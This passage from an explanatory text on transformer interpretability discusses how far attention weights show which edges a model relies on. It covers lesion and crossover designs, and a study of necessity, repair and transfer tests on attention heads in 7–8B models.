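| 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | Double dissociation between the edges |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Single dissociation; "Lima" may have another route |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Edges unused, or backed up |
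| 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | General disruption, or both facts needed each time |
| 1.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 1.5 | Double dissociation, with the other city competing |

The top row supports using the weights to infer which edges the model relies on, but only if the weights also perform best in the ranking comparison and the controls come out as predicted. We could then conclude that, in this model, on prompts that state where two people live and ask about one of them, the answer depends on the edges that these heads weight heavily, and more so than on lighter edges or on equally heavy edges to uninformative words.

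If weight times vector length ranks the edges better than weight alone, it makes sense for the heatmap to plot the product. If cutting low-weight edges of the same total size does as much damage, we learn very little about heatmaps from the crossover. It mainly confirms that the model needs the right sentence for each question, which we already knew.

Losses near zero everywhere are the easiest result to misread, because they are evidence against the weights only once joint lesions have made backups unlikely. In a single dissociation, the heads the researcher picked may matter for one sentence and be redundant for the other. The negative losses in the last row mean that cutting an edge to the wrong city improved the answer. The model was using that city, so an edge with a low attention weight can also affect the answer.

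Floro and Benedetto's experiment on cultural identities comes closest to this design, but it produced no crossover because its two tasks depended on mostly the same heads.

### From a set of prompts to one heatmap

The test yields an average over prompts, but someone reading a heatmap wants to understand one answer to one prompt. An average loss of 1.8 could mean that cutting the edges causes a loss of about 1.8 on every prompt. It could also mean a loss of 3.0 on 60% of prompts and none on the other 40%, where the heatmap would be just as bright but misleading. Researchers should therefore report both how often a heavy edge mattered and by how much, just as doctors want to know how often a positive test result is right.

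For a single prompt, the researcher can always cut the edge to find out whether the answer depended on it under that lesion, but the attention weight is then redundant as evidence. The weights save effort only where earlier tests on similar prompts have shown that they can substitute for lesions, and how similar the prompts must be also has to be tested.

A large loss also leaves open what an edge carries. Cutting the edge to "Oslo" might remove the name of the city, the information that a city is wanted, or a signal that the model needs for any answer at all. Experiments in 2026 on attention heads in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters show how easily such possibilities are confused. The researchers distinguished four kinds of evidence about a head:

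- necessity, when removing the head damages a computation;
- decodability, when a probe can read task information from the head's activity;
- repair, when putting the head's normal activity back into the same prompt undoes the damage;
- transfer, when moving its activity into a prompt that asks for a different computation shifts the answer accordingly, and by more than matched controls do.

One set of prompts asked what time it would be some hours after or before a given time. In the Qwen model, removing the five heads most selective for this task lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the top-ranked head's normal activity within the prompt repaired about 82% of the damage, so by these standards it looks like a head for time arithmetic.

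In the transfer test, however, moving the head's activity from a prompt about adding hours raised the log-probability of that prompt's answer by 1.209, while control prompts that kept the computation the same raised it by 1.338. The head seems to have carried general information about the other prompt, not a specific instruction to add. The same researchers ran this test on eight heads or sets of heads whose damage they could largely repair within the prompt, and none passed cleanly.

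These failures do not rule out a head that carries a reusable instruction. The full transfer test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method detected a known task signal when a prompt left the task open, where the signal raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%, but the same signal had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite. The tests of the heads also used explicit requests, so they might have missed a real signal.

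In the example with Anna and Ben, a transfer test would use the same three heads. The researcher would run a prompt where Anna lives in Cairo, record what the heads' edges carry from "Cairo", and insert it into the original run in place of what they carry from "Oslo". If the edges convey the city, the model should then answer "Cairo". Inserting content from a differently worded prompt where Anna still lives in Oslo should leave the answer unchanged.
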